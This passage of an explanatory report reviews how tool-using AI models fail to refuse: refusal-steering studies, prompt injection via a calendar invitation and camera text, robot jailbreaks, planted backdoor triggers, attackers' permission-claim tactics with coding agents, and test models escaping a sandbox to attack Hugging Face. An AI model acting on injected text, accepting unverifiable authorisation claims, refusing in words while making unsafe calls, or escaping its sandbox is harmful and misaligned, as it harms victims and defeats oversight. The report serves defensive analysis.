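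The researchers recorded the calls but did not execute them, so it is also somewhat uncertain how much harm the calls would do. In one case, a user asked Gemma to pull a patient's full record quietly, without an access request. Gemma refused in text and asked for the patient's ID, but in the same turn it produced a call for the protected record of patient 12345, an ID the user had not given. A real system might have returned nothing or another patient's record.

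The keyword rules can also flag harmless calls. One rule flags any search containing the word "contraindicated", even though a careful doctor might use it. The 20 rules flagged 1.4 to 3.4% of the benign runs with tools. False alarms at that rate could explain very little of Qwen's 52% but might account for a noticeable part of Command R's 10%. Keyword matching affected only the scoring of calls, because a language model judged the refusals in text.

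### Restoring the refusal signal

Gupta and colleagues also computed a refusal direction from each model's internal activations on the chat requests, much as Arditi and colleagues did. They then measured how strongly each prompt activated this direction just before the model began to reply. In four of the five cases, all except Llama, activation fell when the model had tools.

In all five models, lower activation predicted an unsafe call. If we pick one prompt that led to an unsafe call and one that didn't, the first has the lower activation 76 to 86% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance.

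A weak signal may predict unsafe calls without causing them. To find out, the researchers reran prompts with tools and reset the signal to its value for the matching chat prompt. If *r* is again the refusal direction and *s* is the value from chat, the activation *x* becomes

*x′ = x + (s − x · r) r*

This changes the activation only along the refusal direction. If the weakened signal were the whole problem, the unsafe calls should have disappeared.

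Most of the unsafe calls remained for Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Command R. For Qwen, 24% went away, because 9% became safe calls and the model made no call in the other 15%. The share that went away was 20% for Mistral, 13% for Llama and 34% for Command R. For Gemma it was 90%, but 87 of those 90 points came from making no call. Of the calls the models still made, 80 to 96% remained unsafe.

The signal therefore seems to affect whether a model makes a tool call more than what the call contains. This makes sense because a safe request for a patient's record and an unsafe one may use the same function and differ only in one argument, which specifies protected data in the unsafe request. A stronger tendency to refuse can stop the model from starting the call, but it doesn't necessarily affect how the model fills in that argument.

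Adding even more of the refusal direction had the same drawback when the addition was large. A small addition reduced the share of harmful requests on which Mistral made unsafe calls from 27% to 17%, without reducing its tool use on benign requests. An addition large enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed about 90% of the benign calls.

The researchers may not have found a good refusal direction in every model. When Arditi and colleagues removed one, refusals fell sharply. In this study, removal reduced refusals in Command R and, to a lesser extent, Mistral and Llama, but increased them in Qwen and Gemma. Only Command R's direction passed a standard check that removing it doesn't disturb replies to harmless requests. A better measure of refusal might have recovered more of the unsafe calls.

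### Image-reading models

In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave models the same request and picture with and without tools, which avoided the problem of reworded requests. In a typical example, the picture shows a pickpocket at work and the user asks how to do the same. With tools, the models could zoom in, label objects, read text in the image or run code on it before answering. None of these tools does any damage, so the experiment measures harmful answers instead of harmful tool calls.

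All 11 models in the main comparison refused less often with tools on each of three benchmarks. The share of harmful requests that they failed to refuse rose by 5.7 percentage points on average. The results for some of the larger models, averaged over the benchmarks, were:

| Model | Not refused without tools | Not refused with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 25.5% |
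| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.6% | 41.0% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 38.7% | 51.3% |

These increases are much smaller than those in the browser study. The researchers also tested Gemini 3 Flash with Google's own image tools, and the rate rose from 33.1% to 48.2%, so the effect is not limited to the harness they built. The instructions differed somewhat between the conditions, but the gap was nearly the same when they cut both sets to a minimum.

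Takehi and colleagues propose two causes. One is context dilution, in which the results of tool calls pile up between the user's harmful request and the model's answer, so the request has less influence on what the model writes. Among requests that a model had refused without tools, failures were close to zero when it made no tool call and rose with each additional call. But a model that is about to refuse has little need to inspect the picture first, which could also explain this pattern. A second experiment gives better evidence. When the researchers repeated the original request and picture just before the final answer, the failure rate fell by an average of 7.6%.

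The second proposed cause is that tools shift the model's focus from safety to describing what it has found. The researchers compared how replies began in cases where a model refused both with and without tools. Without tools, 81% of the replies opened with a refusal or a safety concern, while with tools, 52% opened with a description of the image. This could matter because safety training has its strongest effect on the first few words of a reply. But the evidence for this cause is indirect, because every reply in the comparison still ended in a refusal.

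The content of the tool results seems to matter little. The failure rate was about 34% with both a real zoom tool and a fake one that returned the original picture unchanged, so the tools probably did not weaken refusal by cropping the harmful part out of view.

Neither cause explains the results of Gupta and colleagues very well. They scored the first response, before any tool had returned a result, so only the tool descriptions and the prompt's wording could have diluted the request or distracted the model. A model may therefore have one weakness when it decides to call a tool and a different one when it writes an answer several calls later.

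### Newer models and refusal training

The five models that Gupta and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and four have fewer than 30 billion parameters. Qwen3-14B, which produced the most striking result, also did unusually badly in another experiment. In *Jailbreak Context Lingers*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) paused eight open-weight agents partway through office tasks that gave them a chance to do something unauthorised, such as transferring funds. They then resumed each agent twice from the same point, once with a neutral reminder to review the remaining work and once with a reminder that also mentioned safety and permissions.

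Qwen3-14B took the unauthorised action after both reminders in 85.7% of cases, compared with 28.9% for Qwen3.5-9B, 3.4% for Qwen3.5-27B and 1.0% for Qwen3.6-27B. Newer models can evidently do far better, at least on these tasks, so Qwen3-14B's 52% divergence is a poor guide to current models. After the safety reminder, some agents failed to finish legitimate tasks that they had completed after the neutral reminder. Mistral-Small-24B did so on 13.1% of the legitimate tasks.

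Refusal in text and restraint in tool calls are also partly linked. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven small open models harmful requests along with a link to a relevant web page and a tool that could fetch it. In 33.6% of the cases where a model called the tool, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn. But three closed models fetched the page for only 21 to 44% of harmful requests, compared with 93 to 99% of benign requests for a summary of the same page. Something in their training evidently kept them from making many of the harmful calls.

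Nawal and colleagues also found that a model can be unsafe even if it rarely uses a tool. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of the harmful requests, so it would score very well on a test that only counted tool calls. But it gave harmful answers to 67.2% of the requests, mostly from its training.

The researchers then trained each model on 80 harmful requests with plain-text refusals and 80 benign requests with helpful replies, none of which included a tool call. In three models, harmful calls still fell by 20 to 62 percentage points, while the models kept making at least 95% of the benign ones. The training damaged tool use in the other four. Two stopped fetching pages for benign requests, one called the tool less often for them, and one produced repeated fragments of tool calls. The researchers trained each model only once, so luck or an unsuitable training recipe may partly explain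 why the results differed between models.

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest training models on their tool calls, using feedback from software that checks for forbidden actions. This would target the choice of function and arguments, which mostly remained unsafe after the refusal signal was restored. It would also reward a model for avoiding tools unless the training gave equal weight to completing legitimate tasks.

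## Cameras, smart homes and robots

The tools in the refusal tests mostly handled text, records and money. Tools that take pictures, switch on boilers or drive robots affect everyone nearby, including people who have never used the chatbot. Nobody can take back a leaked picture of their bedroom the way they can change a leaked password. Cameras also give attackers another way to send the model instructions, because a model that interprets images also reads any text in front of the lens.

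### From camera frame to action

Suppose the household's assistant can also unlock the front door, and the owner asks it to let in a friend at six o'clock.

1. The camera photographs whoever is outside. The system should deal with consent here, for example with a visible notice and a narrow field of view, because a passer-by can't avoid the picture later.
2. The harness sends the picture to the model, often on a company's servers. Before it does, the system should check whether anyone may keep a recording, for how long, and who may look at it.
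3. The model interprets the picture. The system should check whether it may match a face to a name, and how much confidence a match deserves. Any writing in the picture enters the model's context too.
4. The model outputs a call to unlock the door. The lock's software should require something that a picture can't supply, such as a code or the owner's approval.
5. The door opens, and the harness records what happened and why.

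A model can refuse only at steps 3 and 4, after the camera has taken the picture and the harness has sent it. Even if the model declines to describe a neighbour, the neighbour's picture may still be stored on a server.

Refusing to name people is also a weak protection if the footage can be sent to another system, because identifying them then takes no jailbreak. Meta left facial recognition out of its first Ray-Ban smart glasses on ethical grounds. Two Harvard students then identified strangers in public by connecting footage from the glasses to outside facial recognition systems, according to Help Net Security's *Smart glasses are back, privacy issues included* (2026).

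### Hostile text in the scene

A prompt injection can enter through a device's camera or microphone. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, lists QR codes, visual labels, voices and text in the surroundings as possible sources. An attacker can put a malicious instruction where the camera will point, without needing the victim's email address.

*Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested this threat to smart glasses and similar assistive devices. Text placed in the surroundings changed the answers of leading image-reading models, especially when they had to give directions or judge safety. A wearer with poor eyesight may be unable to check these answers. Defences that worked on the input and defences that worked on the model's internal representation of it both reduced the attacks' success.

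A model that ignored all text in pictures would miss real signs that tell people where to go and what to avoid. A genuine exit sign and a hostile one may look the same, and the picture doesn't show who put them there. Models have a similar problem with web pages and emails, but it is easier to handle there because software can at least label the source.

### The Gemini calendar invitation

In early 2025, the security researchers Nassi, Cohen and Yair used a calendar invitation to make Google's Gemini assistant operate devices in an apartment. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes how they put a prompt injection in the invitation's title. After the user asked Gemini about upcoming events and later thanked it for the answer, Gemini turned on the lights, started the boiler or opened a window, depending on the invitation.

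Google had tried to prevent this kind of spread by giving Gemini separate agents for services such as the calendar and the home, which only a central model could launch. But the calendar agent passed its output, including the invitation's title, to the central model, which could then launch the home agent.

The researchers also got Gemini to start a Zoom call on an Android phone and stream video of the user to the attacker's meeting. This worked because Gemini could open other apps, and Zoom had its own access to the camera. Removing camera access from an assistant therefore doesn't protect the user if the assistant can still open an app that has camera access.

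Nassi and colleagues scored 14 threats by impact and likelihood and rated 10 of them high or worse. They gave the opened window the top rating, critical, mainly because someone could photograph the resident through it. They considered the risk of burglary slightly less severe. They rated most of the attacks "very likely" because they required only a laptop, the victim's email address and less than a day's preparation. The likelihood score measures how easy an attack is, not how often anyone attempts one.

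A user's calendar settings can block invitations from unknown senders. The researchers say that many people may keep the default settings, and that the victim knows some plausible attackers, such as a spouse, a boss or a former friend. They ran every experiment on their own accounts. They also list the threat of a worm that would email itself to the victim's contacts, which they say an attacker could build from the email theft they demonstrated.

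The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to respond and added confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links and classifiers that look for injections. It said it had tested these defences internally and deployed them before the researchers published. Google called the techniques "theoretical", although they had worked on its live product.

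The researchers estimated, but did not measure, that good defences would reduce every threat to medium or below. They assumed that an attacker would then need expertise in AI, a cluster of specialised processors and months of preparation. They also scored their own set of five defences, which only partly overlaps with Google's. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the paper how well Google's fixes work.

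### Robots that accept harmful commands

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) tested three systems in which a language model plans movements. Nvidia's Dolphins model interprets driving videos. The Jackal is a small wheeled robot, which the researchers used with GPT-4o as its planner. The Unitree Go2 is a commercially available robot dog that takes voice commands and apparently used GPT-3.5.

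The researchers chose seven harmful tasks for each system and tried each task five times. Dolphins had to plan dangerous driving, such as hitting pedestrians. The two robots' tasks included colliding with a person, blocking an emergency exit and finding the most harmful place for a bomb.

| System | What counted as success | Asked directly | Asked again with less context | PAIR | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
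| Dolphins | A dangerous driving plan | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 9 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Jackal with GPT-4o | Actions that carried out the task | 1 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Unitree Go2 | The robot physically did it | 3 of 35 | 34 of 35 | 17 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

A jailbreak that works in chat may fail on a robot. PAIR, the adaptive chatbot attack that beat Grok 4.1 in the aiXamine tests, did poorly in the robot tests because it tended to get explanations instead of commands, or commands for functions the robot didn't have. RoboPAIR, the researchers' own version, adds a check that the robot can execute the commands. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes a similar finding from another project, BadRobot, in which simple jailbreaks often failed to produce physical actions.

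An attacker may not need a method as sophisticated as RoboPAIR. The robots usually refused requests that stated a harmful purpose, but they nearly always complied when the researchers asked again and left out most of the context. Walking forward is harmful only if someone is in the way, so the wording of a command may give a model no reason to refuse. The researchers could build every harmful task in the study by combining the Go2's 24 functions for moving and sensing.

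One of those functions switched off the Go2's obstacle avoidance. The researchers got the robot to call it, after which the robot would walk into whatever was in its path.

The models in this study are now old, and Dolphins never controlled a car. Newer models may refuse more of the direct requests, but that wouldn't stop harmful commands that look harmless. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) cites a more recent attack, Blindfold, that turns a harmful goal into instructions that look harmless.

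Robots can also refuse a request while carrying it out, as some agents did in Cartagena and Teixeira's tests. BadRobot used 230 malicious requests and found three robot-control frameworks susceptible, according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026). One weakness it identified, according to *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026), was that a model could decline in words while writing code that carried out the harmful action.

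Some alarming robot demonstrations did not involve jailbreaks. Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* reported that researchers at Binghamton University made a robot simulate cutting a plastic model hand instead of an apple. They had trained the planning model to change its plan when it encountered a trigger word. This kind of backdoor requires someone to tamper with the model before the owner gets it. The team tested only open models, according to РБК-Україна's *ШІ-роботів можна запрограмувати на небезпечні дії*.

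The Binghamton team also built a defence that reviews each step of a robot's plan in light of the earlier ones. Throwing away a cardboard box is normally harmless, for example, but not if the robot has just put someone's medication in it. The defence addresses the weakness that Robey and colleagues exploited, although one of the developers calls it only "reasonably accurate".

At the GEEKCon security conference in Shanghai, the group DARKNAVY took over a robot with a manipulated voice command and made it strike a mannequin on stage. The group also spread the attack to nearby robots over a short-range wireless connection. Libero's *I robot AI possono essere hackerati e attaccare l'uomo, che succede?* attributes the takeover to a flaw in the software that handles voice commands, so a conventional security fix might have stopped it.

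### What has happened to bystanders

Smart glasses have already harmed people outside the laboratory, largely through ordinary use. Meta's glasses sold 7 million units in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *French prosecutors and regulators step up scrutiny on smart glasses*. Paris prosecutors have opened at least one criminal investigation after complaints about wearers who filmed street encounters with women without their consent and posted the videos online. The prosecutors did not name the brand. Forbes India's *Why Meta’s Ray-Ban smart glasses are causing a privacy scandal* describes similar cases in several countries, in which women faced mass harassment online and some videos exposed their phone numbers.

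Footage can also reach strangers without the wearer publishing it. In February 2026, two Swedish newspapers reported that workers at a Kenyan subcontractor had viewed intimate footage from Meta's glasses while labelling it to train AI. The footage showed credit card details and people undressing, and some wearers had not realised the camera was on. Meta told Fox News, in *Meta smart glasses privacy concerns grow*, that pictures and videos stay on the user's device unless the user shares them. It said contractors sometimes review what people share with Meta AI, and that it filters this material to protect privacy. People in the background have no say in whether the wearer shares footage of them.

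None of these cases required a jailbreak or a prompt injection. Better refusals would not have stopped a wearer from pressing record or Meta from sending footage to contractors. An injection could also let a stranger decide when to record. Nassi and colleagues showed this with a phone but did not test smart glasses.

Bystanders also have difficulty using their legal rights. A lawyer explained in MLex's *Expanding AI smart glasses market set to test UK privacy law* that UK law lets people request their data or object to its use, but they first have to know who has it. In September 2026, Hamburg's data protection authority concluded that wearers of Meta's glasses may generally not record anyone beyond close family and friends. It also found that neither consent nor legitimate interest was a realistic legal basis for training AI on footage of bystanders, according to Mondaq's *Smart Glasses,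 Sighting The Risks*. The same report found inactive software structures for facial recognition in the glasses. Routine identification of strangers through these glasses was therefore still a fear at that point, although the Harvard students had shown that it was feasible with other software.

### Whether ordinary device security is enough

A commenter on a post by Schneier (2024) argued that people should control access to an AI robot as they would to any other dangerous tool, and treat the robot's own rules as secondary protection. Some failures support this view. Independent tests of cheap smart glasses that use the HeyCyan app found that a nearby attacker could connect to certain models over Bluetooth without a password, take control and copy photos. Requiring a password would address this weakness whether or not the glasses contained a chatbot. Biometric Update's *Australia, Europe and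 US move to restrict smart glasses over privacy concerns* reports that Australia's privacy regulator is investigating the app's developer.

Passwords do much less against prompt injection, because the assistant has already logged in. Voice activation has the same limitation. PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* reports that in Hamburg's tests, Meta's wake phrase worked almost exclusively when the wearer spoke it, and false activations were rare. That makes it harder for a passer-by to start a recording by voice, but in the Gemini attack, the owner started the conversation and the hostile text was already in the calendar.

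The indicator light on Meta's glasses is meant to alert bystanders, but the Hamburg authority found it unreliable because its visibility depends heavily on distance and angle. Some wearers reportedly pay to have the light disabled. Two US senators have also asked Meta about its testing of AI features that use the camera without turning on the outward-facing light, according to Fox Rothschild's *Do We Have An Expectation Of Privacy In Public?* (2026). Even a light that always worked would show only that the camera was on, not who had given the command or where the footage was going, and seeing it doesn't amount to consent.

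Physical limits are more useful against the misuse of robots, provided that the model can't change them. On the Go2, the model could switch off obstacle avoidance. *From bits to atoms* recommends against letting a language model directly control a robot's motors. The Jackal already kept its planner separate from the lower-level controls, and the planner couldn't bypass them. When attacked with RoboPAIR, the Jackal still carried out all seven harmful tasks on every attempt, because movements that are safe for the robot can block an exit or help someone spy on a room.

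An emergency stop can prevent a collision if someone is close enough to see it coming, but it helps less when the owner is out. Nassi and colleagues note that someone who is away might not discover for hours or days that the boiler is on, and stopping a video stream doesn't retrieve footage that has already been sent.

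## Recorded misuse of chatbots with tools

Most of the attacks described so far took place in tests, but people have also used chatbots with tools to attack real organisations, mostly through coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A coding agent runs commands on its user's computer and can reach other machines over the internet, so an attacker can use it to break into networks as well as to write software.

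### The extortion case

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and then demanded money in exchange for not publishing it. In the file of standing instructions that accompanies every Claude Code session, the criminal falsely described the work as network security testing under official support contracts. The file also set out the criminal's preferred attack methods.

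A criminal used Claude Code to scan thousands of VPN endpoints, which staff use to connect to an organisation's network from outside. Claude Code helped the criminal enter networks, collect passwords and copy files, and it disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools. It then analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand and wrote ransom notes asking for $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. The stolen material included patient records, social security numbers and export-controlled defence documents.

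Anthropic estimates that the operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. It does not say whether any of them paid, or how it discovered the operation. It banned the accounts and began building a classifier to detect this kind of activity.

Anthropic has described the criminal's role in different ways. Jacob Klein, who heads its threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop. In November, the company wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop" and had directed the operation. Both descriptions could be accurate if Claude did some of the work at every stage while the criminal directed it, but a reader who saw only the first would probably imagine much less human involvement.

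### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

Anthropic detected a more automated operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

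The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were running defensive tests. They also built software around Claude Code that divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a server or checking whether a password worked, and gave the jobs to separate instances of the model. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and no instance had the context that would have revealed the attack.

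Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude worked through a stolen database for two to six hours before a person spent five to twenty minutes approving which data to keep. People also chose the targets and authorised the use of stolen passwords.

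Anthropic inferred the percentage from the pace and pattern of the requests, which reached several per second at their peak. No person could type that fast, so this is good evidence of automation, but it doesn't establish a precise share. A person can also do little of the work and still make the most important decision, for example by spending ten minutes approving a break-in. Some of the coordination came from the group's own software, which kept track of each attack and moved it from one phase to the next.

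The operators also had to check Claude's results, which sometimes included passwords that didn't work or public information presented as an important discovery.

Security firms usually publish an attacker's internet addresses, domain names and file hashes (short codes that identify a particular file) so that other organisations can look for the same attacker on their own networks, but Anthropic's report contains none of these. The group relied mainly on publicly available tools, which may explain the lack of distinctive files but not the lack of addresses. Readers therefore have to take Anthropic's word for the link to China, the number of intrusions and the degree of autonomy.

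The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems, and the company banned accounts over the next ten days as it identified them. Monitoring detected misuse that Claude had failed to refuse, but too late to prevent some of the intrusions.

### Threat reports from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its chapter on cyberattacks concentrates on five of them:

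| Operators | Targets | What the agents did | Reported damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group (GTG-20006) | More than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Ran phishing campaigns and rebuilt malware when security software detected it | More than 300,000 identity records from a North African authority, and mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts |
| Suspected affiliates of the extortion collective ShinyHunters (GTG-50014) | Software companies and their customers, an airline, an energy company and others | In one breach, did nearly all the work of copying access tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours | Over a terabyte of data from one technology provider |
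| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates (GTG-10007) | About 50 organisations | Searched security products for unknown flaws around the clock | Student data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency |
| Russian-speaking criminal (GTG-50020) | Hotel booking and financial platforms, then about 30 AI companies in four days | Tested web applications and exploited their flaws without supervision | About 26 GB of data from one victim, and an AI vendor's access keys |
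| French-speaking hacktivist (GTG-50029) | 42 organisations, including political parties, media outlets and think tanks | Carried out reconnaissance, reviewed code and helped develop an exploit | Access to at least 14 organisations and 12 to 26 GB of data, including records of people's political opinions |

People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. Giving the model more autonomy didn't always lead to more damage, and Anthropic notes that a person directed every step of several of the most serious breaches. The company gives few details about how the operators got Claude to comply. It found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which have stricter cyber safeguards.

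The criminal behind GTG-50020 misused agents in both ways, directing their own and hijacking someone else's. An AI vendor ran an automated system for evaluating software, and the criminal planted instructions in material it processed. The system handed over the credentials it held, including the vendor's keys for several AI providers. This is a real case of a confused deputy. The criminal then used the stolen keys to continue the attacks. The stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt to get it failed.

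Stolen keys also weaken the monitoring that caught GTG-1002. To the AI company, the requests appear to come from the key's owner, who also pays for them. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching between them and mixing the requests with the owners' normal traffic. Suspending one account barely slows the attacker, who can move to the next key.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, from early 2026, covers scams, influence operations and the cultivation of American officials, but no break-ins. In one scam, apparently run from Cambodia, social media adverts sent Indonesian men to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist at a dating service. The chatbot passed them on to Telegram, where staff used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing them for ever larger payments. The scammers' own messages suggested that they were dealing with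 hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify these figures. OpenAI describes no jailbreak in this case, and the scammers may not have needed one, because flirting and translating are ordinary requests.

In the same report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but this probably did not prevent the harm. The user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model.

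Google found a model operating stolen permissions inside victims' phones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) analyses PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that the security company ESET first identified. The program works as a harness of its own:

1. It sends Google's Gemini model a prompt that assigns a harmless persona and presents the job as a calculation about positions on a screen.
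2. It adds a goal and a text description of everything currently on the phone's screen.
3. Gemini returns an action, such as a tap or swipe, with its coordinates.
4. The program performs the action as though the phone's owner had touched the screen.

In earlier analyses, the program used this loop to keep itself running. Because the goal is supplied separately from the fixed prompt, Google concluded that the program's developers had designed it to be used for other goals too. Google disabled the infrastructure behind the program and found no apps in its official store that contained the program.

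Google also saw a suspected Chinese group use agent frameworks to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. It describes automated searching and testing but does not report a successful theft.

In July 2026, Microsoft's threat researchers described a method of attacking hotel guests through the Wi-Fi, which they called CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic reports that GTG-20006 used the same method. The group changed settings at companies that run hotel Wi-Fi so that guests' traffic went to the group's own servers, which then tried to install malware on the guests' devices.

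OpenAI (2025) had argued the previous October that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster, and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. That claim now needs some qualification, because in May 2026 Google reported the first case in which it believed criminals had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, although it didn't think they had used Gemini. The GTG-10007 group also found several unknown flaws with Claude's help. Anthropic still agrees with much of OpenAI's argument. It found that the five operations relied on familiar techniques such as phishing and stolen passwords, although such operations now required less skilled labour.

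### The logs that attackers left behind

The companies' reports contain little about how attackers talk to the models. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network equipment maker Cisco, published an analysis of more direct evidence: prompt histories, instruction files and other traces from attackers' computers. Coding agents save such files on the machine where they run, and the attackers had accidentally exposed them online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

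Talos found that attackers usually just claimed to own the target or to have permission to test it, and it found no sophisticated encoding or other technical tricks. Many described the work as a bug bounty or a capture-the-flag contest, in which participants hack systems set up for the purpose. A Russian-speaking fraudster saved a note in the model's memory that all targets were "pre-approved", so that the claim applied to every later conversation. The models had no way to check such claims. Other attackers split a risky project over several sessions or described attacks with neutral verbs.

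| Operator | Claim | What the model did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice building a tool to overload websites | Stress-testing a home network | Wrote the tool, then objected to later requests | The operator apparently controlled nearly 2,000 Android TVs |
| Brazilian Portuguese-speaking security tester | "My own site" or "my own server" | Ran more than 500 commands, including password guessing | About 1.9 million passwords tried at one target, none successful |
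| Chinese-speaking operator | Capture-the-flag contest | Performed more than 4,200 tool actions in two sessions | Access to recordings from live camera services, but a failed attempt to take over a server |
| Spanish-speaking operator attacking apps on Telegram | Persona of a hacker named Alex | The first model refused, and an uncensored one probed the apps by itself | One app's database, with more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records |

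In one exchange with a model, the owner of an old social network called Tubely wanted to email tens of millions of addresses, supposedly about account changes. The model first objected that many of the people had never joined Tubely and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When the owner replied that the addresses came from Tubely's former users, the model dropped its objection and suggested that the dataset names, which pointed to other companies, were just internal labels. The owner had not offered that explanation, and other files on the machine contradicted it.

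Models refused some requests. The Brazilian tester's assistant declined to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, and it wouldn't build a fake human resources form for stealing passwords. In other sessions, a short claim of ownership was enough to start active attacks. The novice's model delivered a working tool before it began to object, and its objections only made further changes slow and frustrating.

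Talos concluded that guardrails "did not provide much protection". Its evidence supports this for the cases it describes but can't show how often guardrails fail, because Talos doesn't say how many machines, logs or attackers it studied. The people it saw had carelessly exposed their files, and someone who gave up after a refusal would have left less behind. In one case of credential theft, Talos recovered instructions and tools but no conversation. In another case, where hijacked computers mined cryptocurrency, the recovered conversations didn't connect the AI to the mining software.

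Some of the claims of permission were probably true. One workspace belonged to an apparently legitimate researcher in a private bug bounty programme. It contained lists of which systems were in and out of bounds, and the model helped produce more than 40 findings. A model that rejected every claim of permission would have blocked this researcher too. The Brazilian tester's files also contained evidence of genuine consultancy work, alongside attacks on systems the tester acknowledged were not part of the target.

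Attackers in another case apparently had to try harder to get past the guardrails. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* examines logs from the infrastructure behind attacks on Mexican government bodies. The logs contain jailbreak attempts and repeatedly reworded prompts. The attackers collected about 150 GB of sensitive data. Criminals can also pay for access to a model that someone else has jailbroken. Google reported in February 2026 that services such as Xanthorox, which claim to sell access to their own models, actually rely on jailbroken commercial ones.

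### Incidents during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an authorised evaluation. The attack did not begin with a jailbreak; OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the models' safeguards for the evaluation. According to Cisco Talos, the models escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, then found and combined real vulnerabilities and compromised production systems to reach their objective. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them.

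Other tests had similar results. Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached the systems of three outside organisations during evaluations, and the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs.

Nobody had persuaded these models to ignore their guardrails, so the incidents provide no evidence about how often guardrails fail against attackers. They do show what models can do with tools when refusal is weak or absent. In GTG-1002, a person approved each move from scouting to attack, while at Hugging Face the agents made that move without anyone asking them to attack the company.

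Talos goes too far in treating the incident as proof that the capabilities already exist and only malicious intent is missing. OpenAI had a very capable model, the computing power to run more than a thousand agents, and the ability to relax the safeguards itself. An outside attacker would have to steal or jailbreak such a model and keep it cooperating over many steps while the developer monitored it, or wait until an open-weight model became equally capable.

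### Relying on the developers' evidence

Much of the record comes from the companies whose products the attackers used. These companies have the best access to the conversations, but they see only their own platforms and decide which cases to publish. Anthropic says that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Although 80% of the users had misused Claude Code, only 54 (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, which means going from one machine to others inside a network, while 560 (67%) used it to develop malware. Most of these users therefore had an agent but used it mainly to prepare attacks, whereas in the extortion and espionage cases agents worked inside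 victims' networks.

This sample has its own bias, because the researchers included only accounts with enough detail to classify. The share of users rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though the researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The ratings also come from Anthropic's own scoring system, which draws partly on the company's classifiers.

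Developers' incentives could distort the record in either direction. Publicising a dramatic case advertises a model's power and the skill of the team that caught the attacker, but a company has less reason to publicise an attack it noticed late. Attackers who were never caught, or who ran an open-weight model on their own computers, don't appear in these reports. The National (2026) quotes an X user who complained that the media repeat Anthropic's unverifiable claims without asking meaningful questions.

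That complaint applies more to the GTG-1002 report than to its successor. In September 2026, Anthropic listed internet addresses or domains for several of the cyber operations, which other security teams can search for. Microsoft had already described one of the methods independently. Talos and Oasis Security examined logs from the attackers' side, which show the same kinds of misuse. These firms aren't disinterested either, since Cisco, which owns Talos, sells security products and benefits when customers worry about new threats.

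The damage is harder to confirm than the conversations. A developer may see a scammer's boast about the day's takings or an agent's claim to have stolen a password, but the scammer may be exaggerating, and Claude is known to have made up results. Victims and investigators could confirm or refute many of these claims, but most of the reports don't name the victims.

None of these sources gives the number of comparable requests that models refused, so nobody can calculate how often a false claim of permission works. An increase in published cases could mean more attackers, better detection or a greater willingness to publish.

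## Limiting what a bypassed model can do

The software that receives an agent's tool calls can enforce limits even when someone has bypassed the model's guardrails. For example, a mail server that rejects every message to an unknown address will still block one that someone persuaded the model to write.

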